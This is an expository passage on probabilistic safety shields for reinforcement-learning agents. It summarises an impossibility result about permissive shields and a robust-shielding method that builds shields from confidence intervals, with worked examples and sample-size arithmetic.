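A shield that permits no risk can guarantee safety without blocking any action unnecessarily. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that this combination is impossible in general once the permitted risk is above zero, even if every probability is known exactly.

We can adapt a small example from their proof to the robot. A coin toss sends the robot into a left-hand or right-hand corridor. Each corridor has a safe route and a shortcut with a 0.02 chance of destroying the robot. The limit on the total risk is 0.01.

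A robot that plans to take the shortcut only on the left has a total risk of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, which is acceptable. The risk is the same if it plans to take the shortcut only on the right. If it plans to take the shortcut on either side, the total risk is 0.02, which is over the limit.

Suppose the robot is in the left-hand corridor and wants to take the shortcut. The shield has no information about what the robot would have done on the right. If it blocks the shortcut, it interferes with a robot that would have been careful on the right and was therefore within the limit. If it allows the shortcut, it has to block the right-hand shortcut, which interferes with a robot that would have been careful on the left.

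When the limit is zero, the shield can block both shortcuts without information about what would have happened in the other corridor. This doesn't interfere with any acceptable plan, because any plan that might take a shortcut exceeds the limit.

Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. An optimistic shield works on the assumption that the robot would have been as careful as possible in the other corridor. It never blocks an acceptable plan, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield works on the opposite assumption and keeps the risk within the limit, but in their tests it permitted only the actions a zero-risk approach would allow.

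A third kind of shield commits to one way of dividing the risk, such as allowing the shortcut on the left and never on the right. It is safe, but making it any more permissive would make it unsafe. The researchers build such shields gradually from records of what an agent tries to do, adding a permission only if the total risk stays within the limit. They update the shield between episodes. Updating it during an episode could break the limit, because the shield could allow the shortcut on the left if the coin landed one way and on the right if it landed the other.

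### Shields for models learned from data

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) limit risk when the probabilities are uncertain. They estimate how often each action leads to each state, put a confidence interval around each estimate, and build a shield that keeps risk within the permitted level for every set of probabilities in those intervals.

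The shield gives the agent a risk budget. Before each move, the agent has to assign a budget to each state it might reach, so that the average under the worst plausible probabilities doesn't exceed what it has left. In the coin example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.01. It can assign 0.02 to the left-hand corridor and zero to the right, or the other way round, because either assignment averages 0.01.

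Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is safe. They also prove that if the lowest achievable risk is calculated exactly, the shield doesn't reduce the reward a safe agent can earn in the learned model. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' result, because the agent has to commit itself before the coin lands, so the shield can take into account how much risk the agent has reserved for the other corridor.

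No number of samples can prove that a transition never happens, so the researchers assume either that they know the graph of possible transitions or that every possible transition has some minimum probability. Suppose an action has always led to the same state. With a 95 per cent confidence interval, it takes about 370 samples to rule out another transition if the minimum is 0.01, and about 37,000 if it is 0.0001. An even rarer transition could still exist, and the samples wouldn't show that the assumption was wrong.

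The researchers tested the shields on versions of a media-streaming problem, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required level of safety, and agents using them earned higher rewards as the number of samples grew. When the researchers instead built shields as if their best estimates were exact, agents often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. In one version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that the researchers couldn't build a robust shield.

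The safety tests covered 15 episodes for each of three training runs. Even if all 45 episodes had passed without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate would still be about 7 per cent. To show that a system meets a limit as low as 0.0001, an engineer would have to rely on the proof and the data behind the intervals.
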